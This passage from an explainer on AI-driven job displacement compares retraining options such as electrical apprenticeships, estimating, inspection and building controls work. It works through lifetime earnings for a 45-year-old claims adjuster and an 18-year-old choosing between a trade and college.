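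Retraining can recover some of the loss if it teaches a technical skill. The same three economists found in 2005 that a year of community college raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical, mathematical and science courses raised earnings considerably more than the average, while other courses raised them little or not at all. This is encouraging for someone considering electrical work, but the workers who chose to study may have differed from those who did not in ways the researchers could not measure.

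Government programmes have a mixed record. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) studied federal help for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Because some case investigators approved applications more readily than others, the study could compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) reported on a large randomised trial of the main federal job-training programme. It found no evidence that offering funded training on top of career counselling had raised earnings after 30 months.

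Sector-based programmes, which train people for particular jobs in one industry, often with employers' help, have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials in which such programmes raised earnings by more than a tenth, and in the best cases by about a third. The gains came mainly from getting people into better-paid jobs, not from getting more people into work. However, the programmes screened applicants for ability and motivation, and they served low-wage workers. A claims adjuster earning $78,000 has much less room to gain from a similar course.

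In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job, based on savings, age, transferable skills and the density of jobs where they live. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million were in occupations with high exposure and low capacity, mostly clerical and administrative jobs, and the great majority of these workers were women. This group is the least able to live on apprentice pay for four years. If the pattern in *The Hazards of Training* still holds, the women in it would also be less likely than men to finish an apprenticeship.

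### Jobs that mix office and site skills

Office workers who want a more physical job also have options outside the trades. Some construction jobs combine paperwork with site visits, and an office worker may be able to enter them sooner than a trade.

Cost estimators work out how much money, material, time and labour a building job will need. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cost Estimators*, their median pay was $78,740 in May 2025, and they usually need a degree or several years in construction. An insurance adjuster who prices storm damage would already have some of the skills. But estimators do most of their work at a desk, and the Bureau expects their number to fall by 3% by 2035 because software lets fewer of them do the same work.

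Building inspectors seem better protected, because they have to look at the actual wiring and pipes. They earned a median of $74,690. However, they usually need at least five years' experience in a related trade, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction and Building Inspectors*, and many places also require a licence or certificate. An accountant can therefore rarely move straight into inspection, which is better suited to an experienced electrician who finds the physical work too hard. The Bureau expects no growth in these jobs, partly because inspectors can now do some inspections remotely.

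Building controls are the sensors, thermostats and software that run a building's heating, cooling and lighting. A controls technician might reprogram a schedule in the morning and spend the afternoon finding out why a valve does not respond to it. Official statistics have no separate pay figure for this work, but two related occupations give a range. Electrical engineering technicians, who usually have a two-year degree, earn a median of $78,190, and heating and cooling technicians earn a median of $61,010.

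Estimating and inspection jobs carry more risk from AI than wiring does. Brookings' *The AI durability of built environment careers* divided 148 occupations in construction, design and engineering by their AI exposure. The more exposed group, which includes engineers and construction managers, had median pay of $100,105, compared with $58,153 for the rest. Moving from site work towards desk work usually raises pay, but it also brings back some of the risk that the office worker wanted to escape. Estimators and inspectors together hold only about 380,000 jobs, so there are not many positions to move into either.

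### A 45-year-old's choice

The example here is a 45-year-old insurance claims adjuster who earns the occupation's median of $78,000 and plans to work until 65. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in claims work to fall by 6% by 2035. The calculation uses 2025 pay throughout and excludes tax, benefits and general wage growth.

Suppose the adjuster starts an electrical apprenticeship and earns 45%, 57%, 68% and 80% of an electrician's median pay over the four years. That adds up to two and a half years of full pay, and 16 years as a qualified electrician follow:

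total earnings = (2.5 + 16) × $63,190 = about $1.17 million

In the table, the estimator earns $48,530, the 10th percentile for estimators, for two years and then earns the median. The controls technician studies for two years without pay and then earns as much as an electrical engineering technician. The inspector works as an electrician for five years after qualifying. In the last column, pay falls by a quarter after the first ten years, a larger drop than in any row of the earlier crowding example. Robots could cause a drop that large if they learned to do much of the work.

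| Choice at 45 | Total to 65 if pay holds | If pay falls by a quarter after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present job | $1.56 million | $1.37 million |
| Lose it now and take other office work at 25% less | $1.17 million | $1.02 million |
| Become an electrician | $1.17 million | $1.01 million |
| Become an electrician, then an inspector | $1.30 million | $1.11 million |
| Become a cost estimator | $1.51 million | $1.32 million |
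| Become a building controls technician | $1.41 million | $1.21 million |

Over twenty years, a displaced office worker who starts an apprenticeship would earn almost exactly as much as one who takes a new office job at a 25% pay cut. The apprentice would earn about $76,000 less over the first four years and would need the next sixteen to make it up.

This calculation depends most on the adjuster's other job options. If the best alternative pays more than about $58,500 a year, it is the better choice financially. If the alternative is driving a delivery van at the median wage of $21.57 an hour, the apprenticeship is worth about $270,000 more by age 65.

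The adjuster also has little reason to leave early. The present job pays about $14,800 a year more than working as a qualified electrician. An adjuster who kept the job for five more years, lost it at 50 and then became an apprentice would earn about $1.24 million in total, more than one who left at 45. Waiting could still be a mistake if apprenticeships fill up with other displaced workers, or if employers prefer younger applicants. Taking evening classes while employed would reduce that risk.

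Three other assumptions could make the apprenticeship look much worse or better:

- **Finishing.** An apprentice who dropped out after two years and became a delivery driver would earn about $870,000 by 65. With a one-in-two chance of finishing, the apprenticeship is worth about $1.02 million on average.
- **Health.** An electrician who had to stop at 60 would earn about $850,000, or $316,000 less than one who worked until 65.
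- **Employer.** Electricians who work for the government earn a median of $79,820. At that pay after qualifying, the total would be about $1.44 million.

The starting wage matters less. An apprentice who earned $42,640 in every year of training would gain only about $13,000 over the whole period.

The estimator's advantage depends on whether employers still want estimators. The electrician would have the higher total if estimators' pay were more than about a quarter below today's median from the third year on. AI could plausibly cause a fall that large, since estimating is mostly knowledge work. The controls technician's total is also uncertain. If training took one year and pay matched a heating technician's, the total would be $1.16 million, about the same as the electrician's.

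The apprenticeship looks much better for a clerk on $45,000. It would be worth about $270,000 more than staying in the same job until 65, and the clerk would recover the lost pay within two years of qualifying. But Manning and Aguirre found that clerks are among the workers least able to cope with a change of job, which means many of the people who would gain most from an apprenticeship could not afford to start one. A grant or loan of about $28,000, spread over the first three years, would cover the gap between the clerk's old pay and apprentice pay.

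### An 18-year-old's choice

An 18-year-old has 47 years to recover the cost of training. The table compares an electrician with an accountant, whose median pay is $83,680. The accountant spends four years at college without earning and pays $10,000 in fees, in line with Smith's figure.

| Choice at 18 | Total to 65 if pay holds | If pay falls by a quarter after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Become an electrician | $2.88 million | $2.29 million |
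| Go to college and become an accountant | $3.59 million | $2.81 million |

The accountant is ahead if pay holds steady in both jobs or falls in both. The electrician is slightly ahead only if pay falls for accountants but not for electricians, which is what most people who say "learn a trade" expect.

The result therefore depends on whether AI lowers graduates' pay permanently. A fall of about 20% throughout the career would make the two choices financially equal. A graduate who spent five years working in a café for $35,000 a year before finding an accounting job would lose about $243,000 but still finish well ahead of the electrician. The median pay figure also covers only people who became accountants, and many students who plan to do so will not. Smith stresses that most of the gain from college depends on completing the degree.

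A graduate who cannot find office work can still become an apprentice at 22. Starting then instead of at 18 would cost about $263,000, mostly in lost years of full pay. If electricians' pay holds, college is the better bet for a student with more than about a 27% chance of a normal accounting career. A student who dislikes classrooms may have a lower chance than that, and has good options without a degree. All 24 students who completed a Philadelphia high school's welding course in one year found jobs paying at least $50,000, according to a trade-school association's chief executive quoted in Axios' *Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan* (2026).

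Robots are a much bigger financial risk for the 18-year-old than for the 45-year-old. If electricians' pay fell by a quarter after ten years, the older worker would lose about $158,000 and the younger one about $585,000, because the younger one would have 37 years left to work.
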